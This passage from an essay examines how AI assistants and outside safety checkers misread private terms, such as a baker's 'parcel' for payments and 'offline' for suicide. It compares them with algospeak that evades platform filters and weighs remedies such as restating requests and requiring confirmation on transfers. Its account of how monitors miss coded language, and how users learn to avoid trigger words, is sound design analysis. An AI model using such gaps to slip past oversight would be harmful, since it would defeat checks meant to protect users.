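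The baker also shares the term with the assistant. Unlike someone writing algospeak, she wants the software to understand her, because otherwise the mill won't get its money. If the assistant asks what she means, she will tell it. Someone avoiding a filter has reason to switch words as soon as the filter recognises the first one, but she has no reason to abandon "parcel" after the company learns what it means. So there is no obvious counterpart here to the chain of replacements that made codes on Weibo and Instagram hard to follow.

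An outside checker has fewer of these advantages than the assistant. The checker took no part in the conversation, can't ask the baker anything, and may have read only part of the text. It is in a similar position to a platform's moderation software, except that nobody is trying to fool it. The history of algospeak is therefore a better guide to how outside checkers fail than to how the assistant fails.

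People in distress don't fit neatly on either side of this comparison. Some TikTok users preferred "unalive" because the plain word was painful, and a person talking to an assistant may choose an indirect phrase for the same reason. That person isn't evading anything but may be reluctant to explain the phrase. Assuming that a user will cooperate as the baker does is reasonable when a term concerns payments, but much less safe when it concerns suicide.

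### Reading more, asking and checking the action

The most direct remedy is to judge whole conversations instead of single messages. This costs more and means examining more of what people believed was private. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Their complaint concerns human reviewers, and people may object less to software, but software that flags a conversation will sometimes pass it to a person.

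OpenAI's safety summaries are short notes about earlier signs of danger. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

A summary would help with a private term only if it recorded what the term meant. A note that a user "tried to go offline" is accurate, but a reader who didn't know the term would miss the danger. In May 2026 OpenAI was using the summaries only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not help the baker.

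Another remedy is to use a stronger model when a conversation becomes sensitive. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced plans to route such conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A reasoning model might well connect "offline" with what Lines had written earlier. But the software first has to detect that the conversation is sensitive, and if it classifies "offline" as a joke about computers, the message may never reach the stronger model.

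An assistant can also ask what a term means, as people often did in the tangram experiments. Asking takes one message, while a platform that is unsure about a post usually has to choose between leaving it up and taking it down. But the assistant first has to notice that it is uncertain. It might ask about "offline" but not about "home" in the middle of a love story, because the literal meaning fits so well.

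It is safer for the assistant to restate the request in plain words before acting on it. It would reply to the baker, "Do you want me to pay £480 to the flour mill from your business account?" This satisfies the rule and lets her correct the amount or the payee, since "the usual parcel" could now mean any of three suppliers. It also puts a plain description of the payment next to the private term, so even a checker that reads only a short stretch of the conversation can understand the request.

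In a conversation about suicide, the equivalent is to ask directly. When Lines wrote that his attempt to go offline had failed, ChatGPT could have asked whether he meant that he had tried to end his life. It would have learned the answer however it had first interpreted "offline."

Restating also has a weakness, because people stop reading messages they always approve. After confirming 50 correct payments, the baker may not notice that the next one has the wrong payee. The assistant could restate only large or unusual payments, but then it would need a reliable way to identify the unusual ones.

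Payment rules can avoid almost all problems with wording if the company applies them to the transfer itself. The software that makes the transfer can require the baker's confirmation, whatever she and the assistant call it. It receives a payee and an amount, but never the word "parcel". For money, files and purchases, this is the best of these remedies because it works even if both the assistant and the checker misunderstand the term.

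Requiring confirmation works only for actions that pass through the protected software. Suppose the assistant emails the baker's bookkeeper, "Please send the mill its usual parcel," and the bookkeeper makes the payment. The assistant has only sent an email, so the transfer software can't stop it. The company could require confirmation for every email too, but the baker would soon find the assistant useless. To pick out the emails that lead to payments, a program would again have to interpret the words.

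In the lawsuits, the alleged harm came from conversation, so there was no transfer to block. Gray has asked the court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically when they turn to suicide or self-harm, to refuse requests on the subject, and to report suicidal statements to the user's emergency contact. Notifying a contact might save a life if the software recognises the danger. But if plain words trigger these measures, ChatGPT will cut off a bereaved woman who writes "suicide" but not a suicidal man who mentions only a children's book. Users would also learn which words end a conversation and have the same reason to avoid them as people on TikTok.
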